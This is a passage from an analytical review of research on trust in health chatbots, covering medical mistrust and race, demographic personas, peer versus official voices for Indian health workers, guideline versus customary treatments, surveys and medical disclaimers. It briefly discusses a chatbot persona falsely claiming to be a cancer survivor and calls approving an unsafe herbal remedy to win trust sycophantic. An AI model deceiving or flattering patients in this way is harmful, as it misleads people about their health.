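People with lower mistrust clearly preferred the physician to the AI, as participants did in most of the label experiments. In the higher-mistrust group, the gap between the two was not statistically significant, and Lee and Rich conclude that this group found them equally trustworthy. But the published averages and standard errors are compatible with a true gap anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, so it could be as large as in the lower-mistrust group. The two groups' gaps also don't differ significantly.

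The gap narrowed mainly because the higher-mistrust group trusted the physician less. That group also trusted the AI slightly less than the other group did, so the experiment provides no evidence that mistrust of doctors makes people trust AI more. Landrum and colleagues did find that medical sceptics rated an AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak.

Race had no significant effect on the gap between the AI and the physician in this experiment, though later papers often cite it as a finding about Black Americans. Black participants scored much higher on the mistrust scale (3.93 out of 7, compared with 2.55 for white participants), but about a quarter of the higher-mistrust group was white. Within that group, Black participants trusted the screening less than white participants did, whether the AI or the physician carried it out, but they had also reported more mistrust to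 begin with.

*Promise or Peril?* (Parker, Vardoulakis and Harrington, 2026) describes workshops about AI with Black adults in a city in the southeastern United States. Several had seen doctors who doubted their pain. One man waited about four hours for pain medicine, until scans confirmed that he had a damaged disc in his back. Some participants hoped AI could provide a second opinion or a check on a biased doctor. Others distrusted it because medical staff would still decide what to do with its results, such as whether to give medicine to a patient whose pain it had correctly detected.

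Making the AI more accurate would not resolve that objection. The objection matters more when the user needs a prescription than when she can follow the advice on her own, as with the ibuprofen question.

The participants were probably more optimistic about AI than most people. Parker and colleagues, who all work at Google, recruited 18 people from the company's pool of research volunteers and required some familiarity with AI or experience in health. Fourteen of the 18 expected AI to reduce racial bias in medicine, compared with 44% in a national survey. One man still believed that AI would not discriminate against him even after the group discussed how biased data can produce biased tools.

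Lee and Rich found a similar divide when they interviewed 21 people, most of them with medium or high mistrust of medicine. Six interviewees, three Black and three white, thought AI could not be unfair. Another six, all Black and with medium or high mistrust, worried about bias before the researchers raised it. They wanted to know how accurate the AI was on darker skin. In this small group, mistrust was associated with asking a more useful question, because people need that information to decide how far to trust a skin classifier.

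The researchers then showed the interviewees several descriptions of the same AI. Fifteen of the 21 preferred one that promised to eliminate racial and other discrimination, although the most mistrustful doubted that the promise was sincere or would work. One woman began to worry about fairness only after reading a statement about it. A company can make such a promise whether or not its system works well on dark skin, so the promise could raise trust without making that trust better calibrated.

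### Money, bodily experience and intentions

Baseman and colleagues examined mistrust in more depth by interviewing 16 residents of two subsidised apartment buildings in a Southern US city. Fifteen were Black, 12 were in their sixties or seventies, and 14 had type 2 diabetes. The interviews were mostly about doctors. The researchers asked about AI only at the end, when they described an imagined system that would examine images of people's feet for diabetic ulcers. Any conclusion about what the residents might think of a chatbot is therefore an inference.

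The residents talked about money and short appointments, but few brought up historical injustices. One recalled a doctor who made a diagnosis without even touching the patient's hand. Others suspected that doctors order unnecessary tests, or that drug companies reward them for prescribing. Someone with these suspicions might also ask who pays for a chatbot and who profits from its recommendations. Baseman and colleagues think developers should disclose this. Disclosure would help users judge a company's motives, and could help them judge answers that benefit the company, such as a recommendation for its own product.

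The residents also disagreed about what makes medical advice believable. Some trusted doctors because of their training, while others trusted whatever made their bodies feel better. One insisted that something was wrong even though an X-ray had shown nothing. A doctor persona would presumably appeal more to people who value credentials, and might do little for someone who judges medicine by results.

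What people feel in their bodies can reveal a missed diagnosis, but it is a poor guide to conditions that cause no symptoms. Diabetes, for example, can damage the nerves in the feet so that an ulcer doesn't hurt. One resident stopped taking several prescribed drugs and later heard from a doctor that things were going well. Stopping may have been a good decision, but people can feel fine for a long time after they stop taking a drug that prevents strokes.

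The residents judged AI mainly by the intentions of the people behind it. One said that computers do what people tell them to do. Some would welcome a system built to help patients. Others said they would trust a doctor less for using one, because medical school should have taught the doctor what to do. In the earlier experiment, people also rated doctors as less trustworthy if they used AI, even for paperwork.

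Some residents thought their neighbours' mistrust was unfair and blamed patients who ignored medical advice. Many said they trusted doctors more when they could ask questions, do their own research or switch doctors. If people bring those habits to a chatbot, mistrust could lead them to check its answers more often. Baseman and colleagues did not test this or whether the residents' research led them to better information.

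### Whether a chatbot should resemble its user

People may more easily trust someone who resembles them, so some designers have given health chatbots names and appearances like those of the people they hope to reach.

In *Trust, Comfort and Relatability* (2023), Harrington and Egede explored chatbot designs with Black older adults. According to Parker and colleagues' summary, participants saw chatbots as a potentially useful source of health information and found Black chatbots more relatable. A chatbot's apparent race, age and gender affected how credible it seemed. But changing a chatbot's race did little to overcome participants' distrust of health care and health technology, which came from a long history.

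People who design their own chatbot do not necessarily give it a character like themselves. Kim, Muhic and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Chatbots with Black Americans with Chronic Conditions*, asked 18 people to design a chatbot to help them during the COVID-19 pandemic. Many gave it the persona of a medical professional so that users would trust its information. One woman instead wanted it to represent Black community leaders, because she thought her neighbours would believe vaccine information only if it came from another Black American. These preferences are compatible, since a chatbot can present itself as a Black doctor.

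Researchers at the University of Washington tested such a persona in a chatbot meant to help Black women book mammograms. In the university's health system, 61.5% of eligible Black women were up to date with breast screening, compared with 73.3% of white women. Marcotte, Langevin and colleagues interviewed 21 Black women, then showed an early version of the chatbot to nine people in focus groups (*Leveraging human-centered design and causal pathway diagramming*, 2024).

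The chatbot's name was Sesi, which means "sister" in Sotho, a southern African language. The name annoyed participants because it equated African and Black American experience, and it seemed to imply a kinship they didn't feel. One said that people who had never been to Africa could not relate to it, and another asked who had made the app. Participants did like a picture of a Black woman working as a mammography technician, a job they would encounter at the appointment.

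For the next version, the team chose the name Ebony, which a focus group participant had suggested. The founder of a local organisation for Black women with cancer picked the avatar. Langevin, Kalidindi and colleagues (2026), in *A randomized factorial experiment to optimize the design*, then showed animated mock-ups to 494 Black women aged 40 to 74. The mock-ups presented Ebony as either a primary care doctor or a breast cancer survivor, and her messages were either direct or polite. A control version gave the same facts about breast cancer with no name, picture or first-person language.

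| Version | Trust (out of 5) | Likelihood of using it to book (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.54 | 3.50 |
| Doctor, direct | 3.68 | 3.60 |
| Doctor, polite | 3.73 | 3.84 |
| Survivor, direct | 3.68 | 3.36 |
| Survivor, polite | 3.68 | 3.58 |

The two doctor versions together scored 0.17 points higher on trust than the control (p = 0.04), or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The survivor versions scored 0.14 points higher, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The average trust scores for the doctor and survivor versions differed by only 0.03 points, so these results don't show that the doctor persona works and the survivor persona doesn't.

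Even the evidence for the doctor result is weak. A test across all five versions found no significant difference in trust (p = 0.29), and the p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after a standard correction for the number of comparisons. The experiment had a 76% chance (its statistical power) of detecting an effect of the size the researchers had planned for, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of the survivor persona.

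The experiment also can't show whether resemblance increased trust. Ebony was a Black woman in every version that had a persona, and the control had no face, name or personal manner, so any difference in trust between them could have come from those features, her race or both. To isolate the effect of race, the researchers would have needed an otherwise identical doctor of another race.

Participants' comments suggest that matching a chatbot to its users can please some and offend others. Many liked seeing a Black woman, and one woman in the control group asked for a Black avatar. Others found the name or picture stereotypical, even though community members had helped choose both, and some felt targeted. Eleven participants who saw a doctor version objected to the name, compared with five who saw a survivor version. One suggested that "Dr. Melissa" would have been just as effective.

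Several women also said the survivor persona made the chatbot seem less trustworthy, because it claimed that a mammogram had saved its life and a program cannot have cancer. Their distrust was reasonable, since the claim was false. One woman suggested a better approach, in which a real survivor would introduce herself and explain that she was using a chatbot to deliver her message.

None of the versions gave wrong advice, so the experiment measured trust and acceptance but not whether users could tell good advice from bad. Acceptance is a more defensible goal here than for a general health assistant, because this chatbot is mainly meant to help women book a recommended test.

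### How much demographic differences matter

Differences between ethnic groups may be small once researchers account for attitudes and experience. In *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, Nadarzynski, Knights and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,287 people in the UK (28% white, 28% Asian and 26% Black) about how comfortable they would be giving a sexual health chatbot sensitive health information, demographic details and identifying information. Comfort did not differ significantly between ethnic groups for any of the three.

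People who had used chatbots before were more comfortable sharing sensitive information and demographic details. Age and ethnicity did not predict comfort in the researchers' final models. Gender mattered only for demographic details, which men were more comfortable giving, and its effect was nearly as large as that of past experience.

Attitudes towards sexual health chatbots were by far the strongest predictor of comfort with sharing information. This is partly circular, because the attitude scale covered whether people would trust a chatbot's information about their sexual health, and people who wouldn't are naturally less comfortable confiding in one. Comfort with sharing is also different from trust in the advice. A user may tell a chatbot about her symptoms because she can stay anonymous and still doubt its answer.

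In follow-up interviews with 41 of the participants, some expected to feel less shame with a chatbot, which may help explain why someone would confide in one before a clinician. One person from Colombia described a strong stigma there around testing for sexually transmitted infections and said a machine would be easier to talk to. Greater openness could improve the advice, since chatbots often give poor answers when users leave out important details. But some interviewees were reluctant to give even an email address, so asking users to identify themselves could remove this advantage.

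A US survey of 617 chatbot users reached a different conclusion about demographics. Ellis, Hamer and Akerson found that education, race and ethnicity affected how users perceived chatbots, according to a summary from CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus. The summary does not include the size or direction of the differences. The two surveys may both be right, because they asked about different things in countries with different histories and health systems. A statistically significant difference can also be too small to guide chatbot design.

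Younger adults use health chatbots much more than older adults do, but there is little evidence on whether age affects how much users trust the answers or how well they spot mistakes. Nadarzynski and colleagues found no effect of age on comfort with sharing information. However, 60% of their participants were in their twenties and fewer than 7% were 50 or older, so the study provides little evidence about older people.

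Familiarity with the technology may explain part of any age difference. Langevin and colleagues recruited women through two survey companies. One company's participants were about five years younger on average and more comfortable with chatbots (3.83 out of 5, versus 3.54). Across the sample, women who were more comfortable with chatbots were more willing to use the study's chatbot. But the companies recruited in different ways, so the difference in comfort may not come from age.

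KFF found that more young adults than older adults had used AI for health advice without later seeing a doctor. This does not prove that young users are less careful, because KFF counted all adults in each age group, and many more young adults use AI for health. To compare how careful users are, researchers would need the share of users in each age group who later see a doctor, and ideally whether the advice was right.

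### When mistrust is accurate

Lower trust is better calibrated if a system works less well for the person using it. Baseman and colleagues cite evidence that leading programs for recognising foot ulcers perform worse on people of color, and they argue that mistrust can therefore protect patients. They also describe research in which Black older adults had to change how they spoke for a voice assistant to understand them.

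Parker and colleagues describe a more serious failure, in which a health care algorithm meant to identify patients who needed extra care used past spending as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so less money had been spent on them, and the algorithm missed more than half of those it should have flagged. Patients had no way to see this mistake, and a general suspicion of such systems would have been more accurate than confidence in them.

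This evidence comes from image classifiers, a voice assistant and a hospital algorithm. It shows that health technology can serve Black patients worse, but not how often current chatbots do so when they answer written questions. Medical mistrust also reflects experiences with doctors and hospitals, which may not predict where a particular chatbot goes wrong.

Mistrust can also keep people from useful advice. Baseman and colleagues cite studies linking it to greater hesitancy about COVID-19 vaccines in Black communities. Marcotte and colleagues identified it as a barrier to mammograms, alongside cost, transport and doctors who did not recommend the test. AI can sometimes improve care for people who have good reason to be wary of it. Parker and colleagues report that clinics using an AI system to screen for diabetic eye disease screened more of their Black patients each year than clinics without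 one.

A hypothetical example shows how both arguments can be right. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 90% of the time for one group and 75% of the time for another, and neither group can tell which answers are wrong. If following a wrong answer is five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, only the first group should follow the advice. Counting each rejected right answer as one unit of harm, the second group would suffer 125 units per 100 answers by following them all (25 × 5) and 75 by rejecting them all. But if both mistakes are equally harmful, the second group should follow the advice too, because it would make 25 mistakes by following every answer and 75 by rejecting every answer.

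Baseman and colleagues object to treating mistrust as a flaw in patients because, they argue, it makes people who have been treated badly responsible for solving the problem. They want health technology to acknowledge mistrust, explain side effects openly and respect traditional medicine. Clear information about side effects would help anyone decide about a drug, but respect for traditional medicine is harder to put into practice. A chatbot could take a user's preference for herbal remedies seriously and still say when one is unsafe to take with warfarin. Approving that remedy to win the user's trust would be sycophantic.

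Developers could respond to justified mistrust by testing their systems on the groups they serve, fixing the gaps in performance and publishing the results. People in Lee and Rich's interviews wanted to know how well the AI worked on darker skin. Published results would let users base their trust on how well the system works for people like them, which they can't learn from an avatar that shares their race.

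## Social norms and local expectations of treatment

A chatbot that doesn't look like its users can still fit in with their community by speaking as a colleague or an official would, or by recommending the treatments that local doctors usually give. In an experiment in Rajasthan, the voice that health workers liked best also led them to accept nearly all of the chatbot's mistakes. In another experiment, in Bangalore, about half the participants preferred a customary but unnecessary treatment to correct advice until the chatbot explained the difference.

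### One answer in four voices

Nearly a million women work in rural India as Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs. They come from the communities they serve and advise families on pregnancy, newborn care and vaccination. Most have a high-school education and little supervision, and expert advice often reaches them late.

Wadhwa and colleagues showed 61 ASHAs in Rajasthan four versions of a WhatsApp chatbot in August 2024. The women had done the job for 15 years on average, and none had used a chatbot built on a large language model. The versions differed in name, picture and apparent speaker, but were meant to give the same medical content. For example, all four said that babies should get the BCG vaccine, which protects against tuberculosis, at birth or, if they miss it then, within their first year.

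| Version | Start of the answer about BCG | Comparisons won (of 61) | Odds of being preferred, relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | "The BCG vaccine should be given at birth" | 22 | 1 |
| Most peers | "84% ASHAs in your block give BCG at birth" | 36 | 2.1 |
| Peer story | "Radhika, an ASHA in your area, said BCG should be given at birth" | 53 | 7.4 |
| Health department | "As per Health Department guidelines, BCG must be given at birth" | 11 | 0.4 |

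Each woman saw two pairs of versions and chose the one she preferred from each pair. The peer story was the clear favorite, and the health department version was the least popular. The odds ratios are only a rough summary, because the choices don't fit well on one scale. Women always chose the "most peers" version over the neutral one, and the neutral one over the health department version, but they chose the health department version over "most peers" in 9 of 22 comparisons.

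The women had good reasons for liking the peer story, since even an accurate chatbot can't help ASHAs much if they are afraid to ask it questions. One woman had typed 1,000 vials instead of 100 into a vaccine record, and her supervisor scolded her in front of 15 colleagues. After that she stopped asking about her mistakes. Another said she could ask the peer version about menstruation or family planning without feeling judged. The department's version seemed strict and long-winded, and one woman felt it was checking up on her.

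### What the workers followed

The researchers then showed each woman four more answers and asked whether she would follow the advice. Two concerned clear cases, such as when to give a vaccine. The other two concerned cases the researchers call ambiguous, where official guidance exists but local circumstances make it hard to follow. In one, a mother wants to give birth in a health facility but her family resists. The right advice was to keep counselling the family, and the wrong advice was to stop.

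The table shows how often the women said they would follow each kind of answer. The counts are inferred from the published percentages.

| Version | Clear, right | Clear, wrong | Ambiguous, right | Ambiguous, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 10 of 18 (55.6%) | 12 of 14 (85.7%) | 8 of 15 (53.3%) |
| Most peers | 13 of 15 (86.7%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 12 of 15 (80.0%) |
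| Peer story | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 18 of 20 (90.0%) | 15 of 16 (93.8%) | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Health department | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 1 of 11 (9.1%) | 16 of 18 (88.9%) | 1 of 14 (7.1%) |

In clear and ambiguous cases combined, the women accepted 34 of the 36 wrong answers presented as a peer's story, 18 of the 33 in the neutral version, and 2 of the 25 from the health department.

The department's voice helped the women tell right answers from wrong ones, rather than only making them harder to convince. They followed 35 of the department's 39 right answers, a slightly higher share than with the neutral version. Their discernment (d') was about 2.7 with the department, 0.9 with the neutral version and −0.5 with the peer story. The negative score means they followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though that difference could easily be due to chance.

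This is unusual for a cue that appears on right and wrong answers alike. The women must have used something they already knew.

### Why an official voice might help trained workers

Several women described how this happened. One already knew the right answer, but the official style made her slow down and compare, which was how she spotted the mistake. The peer story had the opposite effect on another, who gave "a quick yes" to something she did every day. Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that the formal tone interrupted the women's routine and reminded them of their training.

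The wording of the answers suggests another explanation. In the case of the reluctant family, the department's wrong answer said that official guidelines tell ASHAs not to insist. An ASHA who remembers her training can recognise that as false, and the researchers took their questions from the government's training material. The wrong peer story said that an ASHA at her health centre had stopped counselling such a family, which could well be true and which nothing in an ASHA's training would contradict. The four versions therefore did not make quite the same claim, and the error was easier to catch in the official one.

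Peer stories could also override what a woman knew. The chatbot told one ASHA that a child who misses the measles and rubella vaccine at nine months should not get it later. She had never heard this and was confused, but the chatbot added that another ASHA from her health centre had given the same advice, so she agreed, thinking it might be a new rule.

Wadhwa et al. don't consider this foolish. Experienced colleagues often know which advice a family will accept and which referrals will go through, so trusting them usually serves ASHAs well. A colleague also has to face the others if her advice goes wrong. The chatbot benefited from her credibility but had no such accountability.

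Patients might react quite differently to advice given in the health department's voice. Most have had no training that it could remind them of, so a false claim about official guidelines would sound as plausible as a true one. In the label experiments, people were more willing to follow advice they thought came from a physician, and an official emblem could have a similar effect. Patients who mistrust medicine might instead reject the department's advice whether it is right or wrong.

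### How much rests on a few decisions

The 61 women made 244 decisions about whether to follow advice, spread over 16 combinations of voice, difficulty and correctness, with 11 to 21 decisions in each. In clear cases, one woman out of 11 (9.1%) followed wrong advice given in the department's voice, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 40%. The paper treats the fall to 7.1% in ambiguous cases as a further small improvement, but that figure is also one woman, out of 14.

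The main differences are large enough to hold despite this. In clear cases, acceptance of wrong advice differed significantly from the neutral version for both the department (p = 0.030) and the peer story (p = 0.025). The paper reports the same estimates and p-values for ambiguous cases, but they match only the rates for clear cases. Judging by the raw counts, both differences in the ambiguous cases are also larger than chance would easily produce.

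There is much less evidence for the researchers' conclusion that ambiguity itself made the women worse at spotting errors. Across all four versions, the women followed 85% of right answers in both clear and ambiguous cases. They followed 59% of wrong answers in clear cases and 62% in ambiguous ones. They did noticeably worse under ambiguity only with the "most peers" version, and that difference comes from a handful of decisions.

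The questions may also have affected the comparison, because the researchers used five for each level of difficulty and did not balance them perfectly across the four voices. If the department's voice happened to present more of the errors that every ASHA would recognise, it would look more protective than it was.

The women also saw screenshots and answered yes or no, with no patient waiting and no option to call a colleague. Wadhwa and colleagues contrast their results with a review of 89 randomised trials, in which messages about social norms had almost no effect on average. They suggest that such messages work better in conversation than in texts or posters, because a chatbot can respond to the person and build rapport. Their own chatbot could not do either, since each screenshot showed a single question and answer. The results may also differ because agreeing to follow advice is easier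 than changing behaviour.

Participants' familiarity with AI also matters. *We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026), a later study of ASHAs, describes earlier research by Okolo and colleagues in which these workers knew little about AI and often treated its output as infallible. That may help explain why participants accepted more than half of the errors even from the neutral version. Workers who had used a chatbot for a year and caught its mistakes might be more careful whichever voice it used. They might also become so used to the official tone that it no longer made them pause.

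Wadhwa and colleagues suggest combining the voices, so that an answer mentions what Radhika did and adds that health department guidelines recommend the same. They also suggest a friendly voice for general questions and an official one for doses and referrals, but they tested neither idea. A combined message might keep the comfort of the peer story and remind workers of their training, or the story might be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of that reminder.

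### When the usual treatment is the wrong one

Unlike the Rajasthan study, which changed who seemed to be speaking, *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) changed the recommended treatment. Many doctors in India give drugs that clinical guidelines advise against. One study cited in the paper found that 61% of outpatients received injections, although only 5–10% of cases called for one. A chatbot that follows the guidelines can therefore seem wrong to someone whose own doctor prescribes something else.

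The researchers worked with two local physicians to write three cases. For each, they prepared two transcripts with the correct diagnosis, one ending with guideline advice and the other with the customary treatment. A later version of the guideline transcript added a short explanation.

| Patient | Guideline advice | Customary advice | Added explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 35 with a cold | Rest, fluids and steam, with paracetamol for fever | Rest, fluids and steam, with antibiotics for five days | This treatment is preferable to antibiotics, which are for bacterial infections |
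| Child of 18 months with viral diarrhoea | Rehydration solution and zinc | Rehydration solution and an antidiarrhoeal drug | Antidiarrhoeal drugs work quickly but are not recommended below the age of two |
| Woman of 20 with tension headaches | Painkillers by mouth for severe pain, food and sleep | A paracetamol injection, food and sleep | An injection is possible but recommended only in acute cases |

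In July 2024, 100 adults on a large campus in Bangalore compared the two kinds of transcript without the explanation. They included researchers, drivers, security guards and kitchen staff. For each case, they chose which chatbot's advice they would accept.

Fifty-four per cent of participants chose the customary treatment in at least two of the three cases. This is not significantly different from half, although the paper's abstract describes it as a majority rejecting guideline advice. More participants chose the customary treatment all three times (23%) than the guideline advice all three times (11%).

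Among participants with a degree, 64% mostly chose the guideline advice, compared with 28% of those who had not studied beyond grade 12. The overall figure therefore depends on the share of graduates in the sample, which was exactly half.

Many participants expected a medical consultation to end with a treatment, and did not count rest as one. One asked why anyone would take time off work to see a doctor and be sent home without a tablet. Another thought a chatbot seemed like a scam if it began by saying no medicine was needed. Only two of the 100 participants mentioned, as a reason for choosing the guideline advice, that antibiotics don't work against viruses.

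Participants also called the chatbot that recommended the customary treatment smarter, more human and more empathetic, although the conversations were otherwise nearly identical and the researchers swapped them between the two chatbots. One participant knew that zinc was a treatment for diarrhoea but still took the other chatbot's advice because it "seems smarter". Landrum and colleagues found a similar preference for familiar advice in the United States, so it is not limited to India. Which advice is familiar depends partly on what local doctors prescribe.

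### What one explanation changed

The researchers then showed 100 other people from the same campus the customary transcripts beside the guideline transcripts with the added explanation. In this group, 85% chose the guideline advice in at least two of the three cases, compared with 46% in the first group. The share choosing it in all three rose from 11% to 43%, and the share choosing the customary treatment every time fell from 23% to 2%. Less educated participants also moved towards the guideline advice, but still chose it less often than graduates.

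Raghunath and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two groups, but the groups were similar in age, gender and education, and the difference in results is so large that recruitment is unlikely to explain it. They call the added text a "context-aware nudge" because it takes into account the treatment the reader probably expects. If the chatbot doesn't mention antibiotics, its advice can seem ignorant or neglectful to a reader who expects them. The nudge addresses antibiotics directly and explains why the chatbot advises against them.

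However, the explanation acknowledged the custom, gave a medical fact and argued against the other transcript, which appeared beside it with no counterargument. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the change came from respect for local practice and how much from telling people that the alternative was unsuitable. Someone at home would also usually see just one answer.

The researchers also never attached an explanation to the wrong advice. A chatbot could explain wrong advice just as easily, for example by saying that rest is usually enough for a cold but antibiotics are safer for someone who must get back to work. This false explanation also acknowledges another treatment and gives a reason for rejecting it, and it might have persuaded the participant who believed that antibiotics strengthen the immune system.

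Participants' comments suggest that the explanation worked in two ways. One participant said it let them consider whether the treatment was wrong, which is impossible when a chatbot gives no reason. Another said the reasoning was useful because it showed the chatbot was educated. The first participant might reject a bad explanation, but the second would probably be impressed by any explanation that sounded learned. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who were unsure of their own answers found true arguments no more persuasive than false ones, so people with an unfamiliar illness may often respond like the second participant.

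A fairer test would need four groups, with right and wrong advice each shown with and without an explanation. If explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 46% to 85% and acceptance of wrong advice by as much, they would have made people more willing to accept advice without helping them tell good from bad. Explanations could also improve people's judgment, because a true explanation teaches something they can use again. Someone who learns that antibiotics don't treat colds may question the next prescription, whether it comes from a chatbot or a doctor.

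A few participants didn't want reasons for the advice. One said they would take an injection if a doctor told them to, and asked how anyone could judge a doctor's advice. They also wondered why a chatbot would explain its advice, since technology "will not say wrong things". An official voice made the ASHAs more careful, but it would be unlikely to have that effect on this person.

### What surveys can say about culture

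Both experiments took place in India, with small, specific groups of people. Surveys cover far more people and places, but they mostly record attitudes to AI and don't test whether people follow right or wrong advice.

Shen, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences for AI Health Consultation Across Symptom-Severity Scenarios*, asked 2,009 adults across China about imagined situations with different levels of medical risk. People were fairly willing to rely on AI for low-risk information-processing tasks. Their willingness fell substantially when a decision carried more uncertainty, responsibility and possible harm, a drop the researchers call a "trust cliff". People more skilled with digital health information used AI more but also had more questions about its limits and privacy.

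The researchers describe the sharp drop in trust at higher stakes as people recalibrating their trust. More caution may be sensible when the stakes are higher, but calibration also depends on how accurate the AI is in each situation, which the survey did not measure. The survey also covered only China, so it cannot show that the pattern is specific to that country.

*Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. About 89% accepted some use of AI for minor illnesses such as a cold, 61% for moderately severe ones such as appendicitis, and 34% for severe ones such as cancer. The question was about AI in medicine generally, so some patients may have been thinking of software that reads scans rather than chatbots.

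Whether patients in the Global North or the Global South appear to trust AI more depends on the question they are asked. In the North, 37% accepted AI for severe diseases, compared with 29% in the South. But 50% in the South said they would trust a highly accurate AI with a vital decision, compared with 39% in the North.

Even a consistent difference could have causes other than culture. The southern patients were much younger, with a median age of 39 compared with 54 in the North. The hospitals recruited whoever was willing to answer, and Busch and colleagues report that about a fifth of the variation in answers was between hospitals. A country's average may therefore partly reflect which hospital took part.

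Smaller comparisons also give mixed results on how much countries differ. In *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a seven-country survey about chatbots for emotional support, people in Britain and the United States gave the highest trust ratings and the Dutch usually gave the lowest. But *Patients’ Perspectives on Applications of AI and Personalized Medicine* found broadly similar attitudes among heart patients in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. These patients wanted transparency and a say in decisions, and few would hand decisions to an algorithm. People may judge emotional support and heart treatment differently. People in some countries are also more likely to choose the ends of a rating scale, which can look like a difference in trust.

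Risky use of health chatbots can occur even where few people say they trust them. In *Public attitudes and practices toward using AI chatbots for healthcare assistance*, Abdelwahed, Abd El-Nasser and colleagues (2025) surveyed people in the Arab region through social media in 2024. Of the 9,337 who had heard of AI chatbots, only 21% considered them trustworthy for health care. About a quarter had used one for health, and 54.5% of those users had looked for information about taking medicines without consulting a doctor. The users may have been more trusting than the rest, and those who looked up a medicine may not have taken it. The sample was also young and well educated, and 40% of it worked or studied in health care, so it can't represent the region.

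Researchers can learn more about culture by running the same experiment in several countries. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports such experiments, in which a more humanlike chatbot raised trust in some populations and could lower it in others. In the first of these studies, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes about non-sensitive topics. The results support testing a design in the places where people will use it, but they don't identify which features of a country matter, such as its health system, its experience with AI or its social norms. Researchers would also have to plant medical mistakes in studies outside Rajasthan, and include patients as well as health workers, to learn whether a peer's voice makes such mistakes harder to notice there.

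## Disclaimers and explanations of risk

ChatGPT and Gemini always show a notice at the bottom of the screen that AI can make mistakes, and ChatGPT's also suggests checking important information. The wording is the same whether someone asks about a recipe or a drug interaction. Models can also include warnings in their answers, and many people assume they usually do when a question is medical.

### How often answers include a medical warning

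*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 health questions that people commonly type into search engines, asking each question three times. It counted a disclaimer only if the answer explicitly described the model's limits, for example by saying that the model was an AI or wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

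GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model in the study, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Most of the 2024 average comes from one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which included disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. All four 2025 models were close to zero, and two of them, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, included none.

Disclaimers were rarest in answers about medicines. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. Even in 2022, someone taking warfarin who asked about ibuprofen would almost never have seen a disclaimer.

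The researchers also gave models medical images to interpret and found that the more accurate models included fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). They see this as a danger because people may overestimate a model that no longer warns them. The correlation also means that a disclaimer was some indication of a less accurate model, though someone who uses only one chatbot can't make that comparison.

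A later study seems to contradict the decline. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026) put 227 real patients' questions to four models in July 2025. They found that 97% of the 908 answers advised seeing a medical professional, in some cases only if symptoms persisted or got worse. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, explicitly told people to see a doctor in 89% of its answers in this one.

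Most of the difference comes from how the studies defined a disclaimer, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor. The questions also differed, since many in the earlier study were about test results or drugs, while the patients in the later study had symptoms that no doctor had examined, so a referral was a natural reply. Both teams used the models through programming interfaces instead of the usual apps, so neither counted the notice at the bottom of the screen.

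By mid-2025, models had largely stopped describing their own limits but still told people to see a doctor. This advice is more useful than a disclaimer because users can act on it. But when 97% of answers include it, it does little to help them judge which problems need a doctor.

The urgency of the referral is more informative, and all four models gave more urgent advice for more serious symptoms. But GPT-4o told people to seek care urgently in only 23 answers, two of them about low-urgency problems, so at most 21 of the 40 most serious questions got that advice. Nearly all the rest of those 40 got an ordinary recommendation to see a doctor. Someone who has seen that recommendation in every previous answer might not realise that it matters this time.

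### What a short disclaimer does to trust

The German researchers who compared ChatAI with a human scientist had earlier tested a disclaimer on the same sunscreen conversation. In October 2023, they showed the conversation to 508 adults, some of whom first read that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer did not significantly change how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. The estimated effect on trustworthiness was about 0.14 standard deviations.

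Many participants seem to have missed the message, since 55% wrongly answered a question on what they had read about the chatbot's data sources. However, excluding them made little difference, so inattention can't fully explain the results. The sunscreen information was correct, so a large drop in trust would not have been an improvement.

Disclaimers often come with answers that sound authoritative, so the disclaimer can lower trust while the style raises it. In a user study, Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024) compared the persuasive power of limitation disclaimers and an authoritative style (*Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents*). For a health chatbot, the important question is whether either one changes how often people follow wrong advice and how often they follow right advice.

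An experiment with voice assistants had a more encouraging result than the sunscreen study. Reis and colleagues report that participants who heard a disclaimer were significantly more likely to contact a health professional. This was the right response, because the researchers had chosen medical problems that were known to draw harmful answers. Unlike the usual notice, the disclaimer was spoken as part of the answer and told people to talk to a physician before acting on the advice.

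### Risk cards in place of one line

Zhou and colleagues tested a much longer warning with 500 US adults recruited online. A control group of 116 saw only the usual notice that AI can make mistakes. The other 384 read a series of cards that each named a risk, explained it briefly and illustrated it with a flawed health conversation. They had to spend at least five seconds on each card. They also rated how important each risk was and wrote down their thoughts after each set of cards.

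The cards varied in two ways. Some participants read about general risks of language models and others about risks specific to health, although all the example conversations concerned health. Half of the card versions also explained why the failures happen, for instance that a model composes text from probabilities and often can't trace a statement to its source.

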